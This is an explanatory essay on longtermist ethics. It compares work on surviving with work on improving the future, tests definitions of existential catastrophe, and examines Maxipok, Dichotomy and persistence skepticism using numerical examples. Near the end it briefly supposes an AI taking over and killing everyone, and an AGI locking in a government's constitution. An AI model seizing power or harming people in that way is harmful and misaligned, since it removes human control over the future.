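If we average as before and treat dystopia as the worst feasible future, the cautious plan scores about 53. The ambitious plan scores about −33,000, because dystopia is worth −1,000,000 on the view with no lower bound. A second method, which gives each theory an equal spread of values across possible outcomes, puts the cautious plan only slightly ahead. The ambitious plan comes out far better on a third method, which compares the theories in pairs, starting from cases where they seem to agree, such as how bad a given amount of suffering is.

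Moorhouse and MacAskill don't draw a firm conclusion from this. They suggest that on the most plausible methods the unbounded view gets the most influence over choices between futures better than extinction, so a person who is uncertain should still be rather fussy. They also mention the possible reply that people who hold unbounded views would most want influence in possible worlds where they could create even more value than in ours, and might accept little influence here in exchange.

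### Surviving and flourishing compared

MacAskill uses these arguments to support his claim that improving the future deserves roughly as much priority as making sure we have one. He compares the two problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how tractable they are, meaning how much progress extra work would bring. On his figures from the first section, perfecting the surviving future would do 36 times as much good as making survival certain. In general, if S is the chance of surviving and F is the value of a surviving future as a fraction of the best, the ratio between these two gains is

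S(1 − F) / F(1 − S).

This is more than 1 whenever F is smaller than S. In a supplement to the series, MacAskill and Philip Trammell give the range of estimates they consider reasonable:

| Chance of survival | Value if we survive | Gain from perfecting the future, compared with making survival certain |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50 | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 10 | 36 times |
| 95% | 5 | 361 times |
| 99% | 1 | 9,801 times |

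They lean towards the higher figures and settle on roughly 100 times. A civilisation "survives" here if nothing happens this century that guarantees a future within 0.1 of zero on the scale. On a linear view, a civilisation locked into common-sense utopia would therefore not count as surviving.

They guess that flourishing is also 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival. Most people badly want to avoid dying in a catastrophe. Judging by what the US government assumes its citizens would pay for safety, Americans together should be willing to spend over $1 trillion to cut 0.1 percentage points from the risk of a disaster that would kill them all. Far fewer people worry that a distant civilisation will make a subtle moral mistake.

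For the same reason, flourishing may be harder to work on. It's easier to persuade people to act on a fear they already have than to make them care about something new, and many of the issues would need international agreement. MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, which they describe as their least certain figure. They are somewhat encouraged that reducing the risk of an AI takeover seemed just as hopeless a decade or so ago.

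Multiplying the three estimates makes flourishing between 10 and 1,000 times as important as survival. MacAskill and Trammell claim only that its importance is at least comparable, which seems wise because the two ranges that roughly cancel out are both guesses.

### Objections from risk

In his forum launch post, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill (2025) accepts that the argument fails for anyone who thinks catastrophe is very likely. If the chance of survival were 10% and a surviving future were worth 50 out of a possible 100, making survival certain would do nine times as much good as perfecting the future. He cites much lower estimates of the danger, including a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus of about a 4% chance of extinction this century. In the comments, Seth Herd objected that people who have spent longest on the dangers of AI tend to be much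 more pessimistic than general forecasters. Arepo, another user, replied that this could be a selection effect, because people who find the arguments unconvincing have little reason to stay in the field or publicise their views.

Rohin Shah questioned the claim about neglect. MacAskill had written that existential risk could be high only through a major failure of rationality, and Shah replied that such failures are normal whenever a problem requires foresight. For instance, people spend more on local sports teams than on research into ageing, although ageing will kill most of them. MacAskill answered that people do try hard not to die in the next ten years. Another commenter, David Mathers, pointed out that the risk could be high even if everyone were rational, because a company may gain little safety by holding back from a dangerous technology if its competitors go ahead.

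A further argument concerns which worlds we save. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1. The average future is worth 10. But if we learn that we have just prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that our world is the badly run one, and the expected value of its future is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.9.

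In this example, saving the world is worth only about a fifth of what we would have thought. A commenter, Larks, doubted that dangerous worlds have worse prospects. Competition makes dangerous technology harder to control, but it has also driven much of human progress, so a world with a single all-powerful government might be safer but have a poorer future. MacAskill agreed about the historical benefits of competition, but thought it was very unclear whether they would continue.

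### Futures below zero

This section has so far assumed that surviving futures have positive value on average, as MacAskill and Trammell do explicitly. If they were worth −10 on average and extinction were worth 0, an 80% chance of survival would give an expected value of −8, and certain survival would lower it to −10. Improving those futures would still do good, so one commenter, JackM, called work on flourishing more robust than work on survival. Ben West replied that in practice it's hard to find projects that reliably improve the future, and that preventing extinction often seems one of the most reliable options. For example, legal rights for digital minds might protect them from abuse but could also leave humans with almost no power.

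The seriousness of this objection depends partly on how much suffering counts. In a footnote, MacAskill estimates that someone uncertain about ethics should give bad things such as suffering about four to ten times as much weight as good things. Even at a weight of four, the divided future from the section on s-risks would be far worse than extinction. MacAskill still suspects that creating more good is usually a higher priority than preventing s-risks, though he says he is far from certain. He expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create bad things, and he thinks s-risks are hard to reduce.

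### Excellent lives that score almost nothing

Measuring every future against an enormous maximum can also make wonderful lives look worthless. Moorhouse conceded this when answering questions on the forum. He said that common-sense utopia could be wildly better than the world today, with real joy and freedom, yet score only one hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value, which suggests a barren, hollow world.

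MacAskill makes a similar comparison with Cockaigne, the land of plenty in medieval legend, where food was unlimited and nobody grew old. A medieval peasant might think that people in rich countries already live there. We know that many problems remain, and people in common-sense utopia could also have many problems left without realising it.

The low score measures how much more a civilisation could have achieved, not how good its people's lives are. On a linear view, if we discovered that twice as many galaxies were within reach, the score of common-sense utopia would halve, although nobody in it would be worse off. Robins's definition of o-risk combines both kinds of judgement, because whether a future is "okay" depends on what it contains, while whether it is much worse than optimal depends on what else was possible. On a linear view, a future could therefore be better than anything most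 people have hoped for and still be the outcome of an o-risk.

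## Is a merely acceptable future already an existential catastrophe?

A future could be wonderful to live in and still waste most of what was possible. Robins would call the chance of this an o-risk. But an existential catastrophe is also a great loss of value, so the established term may already cover such a future. *“Disappointing Futures” Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* (Dickens, 2020), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a disappointing future as one in which civilisation avoids extinction, collapse and dystopia but never realises its potential. Dickens calls it "debatable" whether such a future is an existential catastrophe.

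The answer depends on what we compare the future with, how large a loss has to be to count as an existential catastrophe, and whether a shortfall can count when no particular event caused it.

### Two benchmarks

Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and surviving futures are worth 25 on average. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 25 = 20, while the best feasible future is worth 100. Now a world government takes power and permanently settles how people will live. Life under it is pleasant enough, and the future is certain to be worth 12. Expected value has fallen by 40%, from 20 to 12, but the future is worth 88% less than the best feasible one.

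If the government fixes the future at 21 instead, we are 79% short of the best but one point better off than we could expect to be before. The government has removed our chance of a great future, but also the 20% chance of extinction.

| The future is fixed at | Compared with | Loss | Catastrophe if α = 50%? | Catastrophe if α = 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Expected value (20) | 40% | No | No |
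| 12 | Best feasible future (100) | 88% | Yes | No |
| 21 | Expected value (20) | None (5% gain) | No | No |
| 21 | Best feasible future (100) | 79% | Yes | No |

Either government counts as an existential catastrophe only if we compare its future with the best feasible one and set the loss threshold, α, at 50%. If the benchmark is expected value instead, a future counts only if it is worth less than 10 at the 50% threshold, or less than 2 at the 90% threshold. If the benchmark is the best feasible future, those limits rise to 50 and 10.

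Greaves's inequality measures losses relative to expected value, which makes sense when we have to choose. Someone who maximizes expected value should prefer a guaranteed future worth 21 to letting history take its course, and it would be odd to say that they had chosen an existential catastrophe.

But this benchmark is lower if we expect less of the future. If surviving futures were worth 50 on average, the expected value would be 40, and fixing the future at 12 would lose 70% of it, enough for a catastrophe at the 50% threshold. If surviving futures were worth only 5 on average, the expected value would be 4, and fixing the future at 12 would triple it. Greaves discusses a term that Ord and Cotton-Barratt suggested for gains of this size, "existential eucatastrophe", which means an event that raises expected value by an amount comparable to, or greater than, all the expected value humanity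 had before. So an optimist could call the founding of this government an existential catastrophe and a pessimist could call it a eucatastrophe, even if they agreed about every detail of life under it and disagreed only about what would otherwise have happened.

Timing can also change the answer. Suppose the government fixes the future at 12 only after humanity has got through the dangerous period, which raises the expected value from 20 to 25. The loss is now 13 out of 25, or 52%, which just passes the 50% threshold. This is reasonable, because the later government doesn't save us from a serious risk of extinction, as the earlier one did.

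The best feasible future is a steadier benchmark, but it differs from "potential" in the literal sense that Greaves rejects. Suppose, as in her case of the narrow escape hatch, there is a 1% chance that people overthrow the government that fixed the future at 12, and go on to reach the best feasible future. Humanity has then lost no potential in the literal sense, yet we will almost certainly end up 88% short of the best. The expected value is

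0.99 × 12 + 0.01 × 100 = 12.88,

which is about 36% less than the original 20. The same takeover therefore involves a loss of 0%, 36% or (very probably) 88%, depending on what we measure.

### How large is a large loss?

Greaves thinks α should have no exact value, because the concept of existential catastrophe is itself vague. She accepts both 50% and 90% as values of α, so two writers can agree that the government will fix the future at 12, and that this should be compared with the best feasible future, but still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe. Learning more about history or ethics wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they mean different things by "large".

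A very small difference in value can determine whether a future counts as an existential catastrophe. In the illustrative example, a future worth 10 loses exactly 50% of the expected value and exactly 90% of the best feasible value. Greaves's inequality requires a loss of *more* than α, so if we use the same rule for both benchmarks, this future is not a catastrophe at a 50% threshold for expected value or a 90% threshold for best feasible value. A future worth 9.9 would be a catastrophe on both, though the difference of 0.1 matters little.

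Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague. In a passage quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, he requires that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". The second condition is stricter than the first. The quiet future from the discussion of s-risks lacks the greater part of the possible value, but the 40% it has is hardly "very little". The post reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for the destruction of the "vast majority" of humanity's potential.

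In *Better Futures*, MacAskill describes an existential catastrophe as a "near-total loss of value" this century. Fixing the future at 12 or 21 would presumably not qualify. This strict standard helps his argument because many disappointing futures then count as survival, and improving them counts as work on flourishing.

To see how much this matters, take his figures of an 80% chance of survival and an average value of 10, and suppose the average comes from a 10% chance of a future worth 82 and a 90% chance of one worth 2. If we assume that a future worth 2 still counts as survival, the chance of an existential catastrophe is 20%. If we instead count every future more than 90% short of the best, the chance is

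0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92.

Most of what counted as improving the future has become preventing existential catastrophe, although none of the possible futures has changed.

Dickens's own rough estimates show the same effect. Dickens gives a 1 in 2 chance of a fast existential catastrophe, 1 in 3 of a long-lasting civilisation that is bad or only slightly good on balance, 1 in 6 of one that is fairly good but not nearly as good as it could be, and 1 in 50 of one that achieves its potential. These add up to slightly more than 100% because Dickens did not want to suggest too much precision. The chance of an existential catastrophe is about 50% if only the fast disasters count, and about 98% if every failure to achieve our potential does.

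A commenter on Dickens's essay reached an even higher figure using a seemingly low standard, which counts the future as a success if it achieves more than 1% of the best possible value. The commenter thought that a future designed around one specific idea of flourishing would probably have far less than 1% of the possible value according to most other ideas. The chance of success might then be below 1%, and existential risk above 99%, even if humanity solved every other problem. The commenter knew the conclusion was unusual and suspected that the argument had missed something.

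One reply is that people with different views could divide the future's resources. If twenty groups got equal shares, each could achieve about 5% of its own ideal, which would be enough if success required only 1% of the best possible value. This assumes that the groups don't waste resources fighting and that none strongly objects to what another does with its share. But if success required more than 10%, equal shares would be too small for any group unless their ideals overlapped or they made useful trades.

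Another commenter proposed judging extremely good futures by their absolute value, not by the fraction of the best possible value they achieve. The commenter defined one "utilon" as the average value of a year of life for the billion happiest people on Earth in 2020, and called a future worth more than 10³⁰ utilons "astronomically good". They didn't want to say that such a future had followed an existential catastrophe, even if the best possible future was more than a hundred times better. Someone replied that the term "existential catastrophe" is supposed to express how much is at stake, and that anyone uncomfortable with the result may not really accept the theory that produces it, which is that we should maximise expected total wellbeing.

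An absolute standard draws on the intuition that a marvellous future can't be a catastrophe, but a threshold of 10³⁰ utilons is so high that most of the futures that prompt this intuition would still count as catastrophes. Common-sense utopia has a hundred billion people at any time. If each person's year of life were worth one utilon and their civilisation lasted a billion years, the total would be 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 10²⁰ utilons, a ten-billionth of the threshold. It would pass a lower threshold, but choosing that threshold would be as arbitrary as choosing α.

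### What Bostrom and Ord say about happy futures

A stable, happy civilisation might achieve only a tenth of the value it could. If it has reached technological maturity, Bostrom's closest category is flawed realisation, which requires the flaw to be both dismal and irremediable. Achieving only a tenth is arguably dismal compared with what was possible, but Bostrom gives no figure for how large a shortfall counts as dismal, or how large a loss counts as "drastic" in his general definition.

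The other condition, that the flaw be irremediable, could be harder to meet. A contented civilisation might keep the knowledge and resources it needs to do better but never want to. As long as it could feasibly change course, its flaw isn't irremediable, even if it never does. A happy civilisation that stopped developing before technological maturity would instead count as permanent stagnation. Bostrom's examples of this include "plateauing", which need not involve misery either. In that scenario, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above where we are now but far below maturity.

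Bostrom seems not to have expected many civilisations to remain between very good and very bad outcomes. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports that he wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures mostly fall at one of these extremes, and less useful if many roughly equally likely futures vary continuously in quality. He also mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. If so, few would stay at a tenth of their potential for long, and exactly how large a loss counts as drastic would hardly matter.

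Ord discusses disappointing futures more directly in a passage quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. He says that if our potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, anything that locks in that state would be an existential catastrophe. His example is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress. He admits that it may seem strange to call something a catastrophe for "merely being far short of optimal", but compares such a decision to parents' choice not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer immediately, yet the choice may have terrible consequences for the rest of their life.

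By this reasoning, permanently limiting a happy civilisation to a tenth of its potential could well be an existential catastrophe. The same reasoning suggests that when Ord describes a dystopia as having "little or no value", he means little compared with what humanity could have achieved.

The comparison with the child works best if people in the limited civilisation have narrower or less happy lives than they could have had. If the civilisation is merely small, like the quiet future, nobody in it corresponds to the child.

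Ord's examples of a "desired dystopia", a terrible future that people choose for themselves, don't settle whether a merely acceptable future is already an existential catastrophe. Each has something wrong with it besides being smaller than it could have been. In one, the world never recognises some important form of injustice. In another, a single fundamentalist religion rules forever, and in a third, we deliberately replace ourselves with machines that can't feel anything.

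### Shortfalls without an event

Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as an event, so some disappointing futures may not qualify, however great the loss. She finds it natural, though not obligatory, to count the founding of the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet as an event. On that view, never founding one is "a non-event in the literal sense", so humanity could stay on Earth and miss an enormous amount of value without suffering an existential catastrophe. An event that made settlement much less likely, such as a permanent worldwide ban, could still qualify.

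A disappointing future can also escape the category because we already expected it. Suppose a great future would be worth 100 and a mediocre one 10. If they are equally likely, the expected value is 55, and learning that humanity is bound for the mediocre future would be very bad news. An event that caused this would lose 45 out of 55, or 82%. But if the great future has only a 1% chance, the expected value is

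0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9.

An event that ensured the mediocre future would now reduce expected value by only 0.9, or about 8%, which is far too little to count as an existential catastrophe. An event that ensured the great future would add 89.1 and be an existential eucatastrophe. By Greaves's definition, then, we could stand to gain enormously without risking a comparable loss.

This solution works only for futures that are worth having. If the mediocre future were worth 0 instead, the expected value would be 1. An event that guaranteed this worthless future would eliminate all of that expected value, so it would be an existential catastrophe even though the future was already 99% likely.

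When Dickens tried to work out how likely Ord thought disappointing futures were, the answer depended on whether an existential catastrophe has to be an event. Ord put existential risk over the next century at 1 in 6 and thought this was about a third of the total, which makes the total about one in two. Ord also expected humanity to realise its potential in the other half of cases, which seems to leave no room for a merely disappointing future. Dickens pointed out that this could be true by definition if any failure to realise our potential is an existential catastrophe. If a catastrophe has to be a specific event that prevents us from realising it, there should be other possibilities. Dickens also noted that a disappointing future can't occur in the next century, or at any other particular time, because it consists of something not happening.

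A catastrophe can be gradual. *Beyond Existential Risk* counts it as an existential catastrophe if evolution gradually and irrevocably erodes everything valuable. Ord dates slow disasters from the point of no return. If our emissions this century made a climate disaster inevitable several centuries later, he would say the existential catastrophe could have happened this century. This works when there is such a point, but a civilisation could decline through thousands of small changes, none of which makes recovery impossible by itself.

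Greaves's alternative definition, based on objective chances, can handle some of these cases because it compares the future's expected value at two times and doesn't require anyone to identify a single cause. Suppose a run of bad luck and poor decisions removes 2% of the remaining expected value every year. No single year would count as a catastrophe. But more than half of the original value is gone after 35 years, and more than 90% after 114 years, so a long enough period counts as a catastrophe under either threshold.

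The expected-value definition doesn't count a decline that was certain from the start as an existential catastrophe. If civilisation was always going to settle slowly at 10, the expected value was 10 all along, so the decline loses none of it. A slow decline is therefore an existential catastrophe on this definition only if humanity had a reasonable chance of something much better when the decline began. This would exclude many of the disappointing futures that concern MacAskill and Robins, since MacAskill thinks we should expect a future far below the best if we survive.

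## Would attention to suboptimal futures change what anyone should do?

If many disappointing futures are not existential catastrophes, people who work only on preventing such catastrophes will do little about those futures. Whether this is a mistake depends on how often the best way to prevent catastrophe differs from the best way to improve the future as a whole, and on whether anything we do now could make a lasting difference to futures in which we survive.

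### Maxipok

Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which contains his revised definition of existential risk, proposes a rule called Maxipok for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole. They should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Robins used almost the same word for the futures that disappointed him. Under Maxipok, a future worth 12 and one worth 100 are equally OK, unless we set the threshold for catastrophe above 12.

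Bostrom bases his argument for the rule on how many people could live in the future. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, it could hold at least 10¹⁶ more human lives of normal length. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (one in 100 million) would then be worth 10⁸ lives on average, a hundred times as much as saving a million people. The figures become far larger if our descendants settle other star systems.

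This shows why preventing a catastrophe could matter more than almost anything that only helps people alive today, but not that it matters more than improving the whole future. If we could permanently make all 10¹⁶ lives better by one part in 100 million, that would also be worth 10⁸ lives.

Bostrom called Maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, and said that there are clearly moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. He also thought the concept of existential risk would be less useful if many equally plausible futures varied continuously in value. MacAskill and Assadi think that they do vary in this way, and that people who follow Maxipok will therefore miss opportunities and sometimes do harm.

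### Two ways to improve an uncertain future

*Beyond Existential Risk* divides the good an action does into two parts: the good that comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the good that comes from making the future better if we avoid catastrophe. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. The letter x marks the action we are considering, and b marks a baseline in which we waste the same time or money. If a catastrophe is worth 0, the expected value of the future is Px × Kx with the action and Pb × Kb without it. The gain from acting is therefore

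Px × Kx − Pb × Kb = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

MacAskill and Assadi call the first term on the right the action's *existential impact* and the second its *trajectory impact*.

Suppose a donor accepts MacAskill's figures of an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10, and counts only failure to survive as a catastrophe. One project would raise the chance of survival to 82%, for an existential impact of 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and no trajectory impact. Another would leave the chance of survival unchanged but raise the value of a surviving future to 10.5, for a trajectory impact of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and no existential impact. The second project would do twice as much good, but a donor following Maxipok would fund the first.

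To test Maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi restate it as a claim that can be true or false, which is that in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For instance, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve 88% of the greatest possible reduction in existential risk. The donor's decision would be a counterexample if its stakes were that high, because the better project doesn't reduce existential risk at all.

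One limitation of the formula is that when an action improves both P and K, the split between existential and trajectory impact is partly a matter of convention. Raising P from 0.5 to 0.9 and K from 10 to 50 adds 40 to the expected value, and the formula attributes 4 of this to existential impact and 36 to trajectory impact. It would be equally correct to write the gain as (Px − Pb)Kx + Pb(Kx − Kb), which attributes 20 to each.

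A more serious limitation is that the formula gives every catastrophe a value of 0. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a hellish future worth −100, and someone finds a way to make it half as bad. This adds 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 to the expected value, but the gain appears in neither term, because the catastrophe is no less likely and the other futures are no better. Using the formula for work on s-risks requires a third term for how bad the catastrophes are.

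### Strong World Government

MacAskill and Assadi's main example of a case where following Maxipok would do harm is Strong World Government. In this case, advanced biological weapons let small terrorist groups kill everyone. If the world's governments unite under a strong central authority, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century will fall from 1% to 0%. But the authority would permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase state control over people's lives, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

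If we ignore other risks and let Kb be 100, then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1 and Kx is 95. The two terms are

(1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1 and 1 × (95 − 100) = −5.

Forming the world government therefore lowers the expected value from 99 to 95. Someone following maxipok would still form it, because doing so eliminates the risk of extinction and a 5% loss is far too small to be an existential catastrophe.

Whether Maxipok gives the right answer depends on how much value the world government would destroy. The table uses a loss threshold of 90% and compares each outcome with the 99 we would expect without it.

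| Value the world government destroys | Expected value with it | Better choice | What Maxipok recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5 | Form it | Form it |
| 5% | 95 | Don't form it | Form it |
| 60% | 40 | Don't form it | Form it |
| 95% | 5 | Don't form it | Don't form it |

In the last row, forming the government is an existential catastrophe, so Maxipok rules it out. Maxipok gives the wrong answer when the loss is more than 1% of the future's value but still too small to count as an existential catastrophe. How much this matters in practice depends on how many real decisions involve losses of that size.

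The case isn't an argument against world government in general. If the risk from bioterrorism were 8%, the terms would be +8 and −5, and forming the government would be better. Real governments would have to guess both numbers, and their guess about lost value would depend on their moral views. Someone who thinks moral diversity matters mainly because it helps people discover what is right might consider 5% much too low. Someone who doesn't care much about diversity might put the loss at 0.5% and support the government.

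### Do futures fall into two groups?

The strongest defence of Maxipok that MacAskill and Assadi consider is that losses of intermediate size hardly ever occur. On this view, which they call Dichotomy, possible futures cluster around two levels of value, one near zero and one very high, and nothing we do can move the future outside these clusters. If so, we can do a great deal of good by moving probability from the low cluster to the high one, but very little by improving a future within its cluster.

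This works only if the clusters are very narrow. A future worth 95 and one worth 100 could easily belong to the same high cluster, and the difference between them was enough to make Maxipok give the wrong answer about the world government. MacAskill and Assadi also assume that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters. But these differences must also be small compared with the good we could do by reducing the risk of catastrophe. If we could reduce that risk by at most 1 percentage point, even a 5% difference between good futures would matter more than that reduction.

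One reason to believe Dichotomy is that civilisations might tend to converge on the best way of doing things. On this view, any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve something like 90%. Convergence on something mediocre would also support Maxipok, because if cultural evolution pushed every surviving civilisation towards the same arrangement whatever we did, we could only affect whether civilisation survives.

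MacAskill and Assadi test the idea by imagining an immortal dictator who rules the world. That world's future would depend mostly on what the dictator wanted. The dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded by them. With no competitors, the dictator would face no evolutionary pressure towards any particular choice. Even without a dictator, people might understand the evolutionary forces acting on them well enough to resist them together.

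A better argument for convergence is that people may spend a larger share of their money on doing good as they become extremely rich. Most people benefit less from each extra unit they spend on themselves, but someone who wants to do good may value the thousandth life saved as much as the first. Suppose a person's satisfaction is ln(x) + 0.001y, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. They will spend the first 1,000 units on themselves and everything after that on doing good. With a budget of 1,000 they give nothing away, but with a million they give away 99.9%. If future people are rich enough, even a weak wish to do good could determine how they use most of their resources.

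MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires don't level off. Someone might want to live as long as possible, or to collect as many star systems as they can. One person's desire to be the richest in the world can be satisfied, but if many people have it, they can compete without limit. Moral desires can also be misguided, and an immensely rich civilisation might spend nearly everything on temples to its god.

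A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum still saw some reason to expect agreement, because people who want to do whatever is right may come to share moral beliefs as they exchange evidence. But if one person simply wants to help chickens and another simply wants to help cows, no evidence will make them agree. So convergence depends partly on which kind of moral motive is more common. And it would lead to a near-best future only if the shared view was roughly correct.

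Dichotomy could also be true because value has a low upper bound that nearly every decent future comes close to. Bounded value has the problems described earlier, and this bound would also have to fall within a narrow range. It would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it, but high enough that we aren't already close to it. If we were, a long future would add little.

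### How much better are the best uses of resources?

The last argument for Dichotomy that MacAskill and Assadi discuss is that the best uses of resources may be vastly better than all the others people are likely to choose. They call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If only pleasure matters, for example, valorium might be the kind of computer that generates the most pleasure from a given amount of energy. A civilisation that produced it would have an enormously good future, and any other civilisation would achieve almost nothing by comparison. Their more precise version requires the best uses to be over a thousand times as good as the average of the other likely uses that have positive value.

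Whether resources are put to their best uses depends on what future people are likely to do with them, and some of those people will probably be trying to do good. The fact that the best uses are far better than almost all possible uses isn't enough to show that they're unlikely. Nearly every way of arranging matter fails to make a working car, but we still expect General Motors to produce cars.

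Some people have described experiences that seem to support the argument. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, said that a few seconds of the bliss it brought him could be worth ten years of life. If we take him literally and assume the bliss lasted three seconds, it would be about a hundred million times as good as an ordinary moment.

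Research on perception suggests a less extreme picture. Our sense of how bright, loud or heavy something is grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Some evidence suggests that pleasure works this way too. But differences between kinds of experience could be enormous. A parent holding a new baby might feel something many times better than the pleasure of ice cream, even if having twins wouldn't double the feeling.

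Suppose you could have either ten years that are throughout as good as the best experiences of your life, or three days of the best experience any being could have, followed by a neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. The three days would contain more wellbeing if the best possible experience were more than about 1,200 times as good as your own best. MacAskill and Assadi think the ten good years seem better, or that it is at least unclear which is better.

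MacAskill and Assadi admit that we might lack imagination. There was no evolutionary pressure to make our happiest moments as intense as possible. An animal can be killed in a few minutes and lose all its chances of reproducing, but nothing can help it nearly as much in so short a time. This may be why terrible pain is so much easier to produce than rapturous joy. Beings with a different history might be capable of joy as intense as our worst pain. MacAskill and Assadi therefore remain agnostic about how much better the best uses are.

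### Divided resources

Even if valorium is thousands of times better than anything else, Dichotomy doesn't follow, because people with different values might divide up the universe. If the groups that make valorium control 10% of all resources and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future has about 10% of the value it could have had, and if they control half, about 50%. Increasing their share from 10% to 11% before people settle other star systems would be an enormous improvement, though it wouldn't prevent an existential catastrophe. Individuals might also divide their own resources between doing good and pursuing other aims, so there could be intermediate outcomes within each group.

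The same forum commenter pointed out that the argument works differently if there are many groups. If 10,000 groups each had an independent 10% chance of using their resources perfectly and otherwise achieved nothing, their successes and failures would average out, and almost every surviving future would have between 9% and 11% of the value of a perfect universe. With only ten groups, there would be about a 35% chance that all of them would fail. So if space is divided finely enough, surviving futures will be very similar in value, and it may be best to concentrate on surviving until the division happens.

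This affects whether the resulting futures are disappointing. On the scale used here, a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go scores 100, and in this example that future achieves only about 11% of perfection. A typical surviving future would waste nine tenths of the universe but still score about 90, enough to be near-best, because there was never a realistic chance of doing much better.

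The example assumes that the groups succeed or fail independently and that we can't change their chances. Both assumptions are doubtful, since all the groups would come from the same civilisation and inherit many of its beliefs. If better moral education before the division raised every group's chance from 10% to 11%, nearly all surviving futures would improve by about a tenth.

Another commenter thought that most of the value at stake depends on whether humanity reflects thoroughly on what to do with its future, and on how much of the universe people then use in line with their conclusions. Without such reflection, this commenter expected us to achieve little more than 0% of the possible value, because a mistake about any one of many important questions could ruin the result. If people struck a grand bargain to use 30% of resources in line with the conclusions of such reflection, we might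 achieve about 30% of the possible value, which is another intermediate outcome we might be able to influence.

### Uncertainty about which picture is right

MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that we should be very unsure whether Dichotomy is true. Suppose we give equal weight to two forecasts. In one, the future has a 20% chance of being worth 0 and an 80% chance of being worth 100. In the other, it is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100. Combining them gives a 40% chance of a future worth between 10 and 90, so even someone who thinks Dichotomy is as likely to be true as false shouldn't ignore intermediate futures.

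MacAskill and Assadi admit that this is too quick. If the best future were worth a million when Dichotomy is true and only 100 when it is false, the intermediate futures would hardly affect our decisions. Someone might think the stakes differ in this way because, for example, they believe that civilisations will converge only if there are objective moral truths, and that much less is at stake if there are none. MacAskill and Assadi reply that people could know the objective moral truth and still not act on it, so its existence doesn't make convergence likely.

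The valorium argument is harder to dismiss because, on some ways of comparing moral theories, the best future is much better if it is right. MacAskill and Assadi object that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that valorium is 1,000 times as good as ordinary uses, a 1% chance that it is 100,000 times as good, and a 0.1% chance that it is 10 million times as good. These possibilities add 100, 1,000 and 10,000 to the expected ratio, so the least likely one adds the most, and we could keep adding more extreme ones.

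This objection also weakens an earlier argument of MacAskill's. *No Easy Eutopia*, which he wrote with Moorhouse, uses a small chance of an enormous ratio to support the claim that great futures are hard to reach. If extreme possibilities shouldn't dominate when we ask whether futures fall into two groups, it is unclear why they should dominate when we ask how far a typical future falls short.

### Do smaller changes last?

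Even if futures could vary continuously in value, we might have no lasting influence on which one we get. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the term "persistence skepticism" for the view that the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade, including those of world wars and global dictatorships.

Suppose the world government's harm halved every thousand years instead of continuing forever. If the value of the future were spread evenly over a billion years, the total loss would be less than one ten-millionth of that value, and reducing extinction risk by 1 percentage point would be over 100,000 times more important. Following Maxipok would then be right in the case that was supposed to refute it.

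But a persistence sceptic has no reason to follow Maxipok in general, because Maxipok also requires preventing permanent dictatorships, and the sceptic thinks every dictatorship will end. Persistence scepticism instead supports a narrower rule that MacAskill and Assadi call Max-PS: maximise the chance that civilisation originating with humans survives. AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals we intend, would matter little under Max-PS, because if an AI took over and killed everyone, the civilisation it built would still have originated with humans.

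In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill went further. He thought that if a biological catastrophe killed everyone, another species capable of advanced technology would probably evolve while the Earth was still habitable. Bostrom considered this far from certain, and warned that a new intelligent species might lack the qualities we have reason to value. If MacAskill is right, some of the damage from human extinction might also be temporary.

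MacAskill and Assadi reject persistence skepticism because they think two developments could make changes permanent. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can. A government could have an AGI enforce a constitution. Human officials die and their successors have different ideas, but an AGI could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check its goals against the originals.

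The other development is the settlement of space. If a small group holding a star system could defend it against a much more powerful attacker, the first division of the stars might last indefinitely. MacAskill and Assadi think such a defence is plausible because the distances are enormous and a target light years away is hard to hit. Defenders could also surround themselves with dust clouds, or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted.

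Less permanent events could matter by influencing more permanent ones. A dictator who expected to keep power for ten years might use the time to secure another twenty, and then develop an AGI that made the regime permanent.

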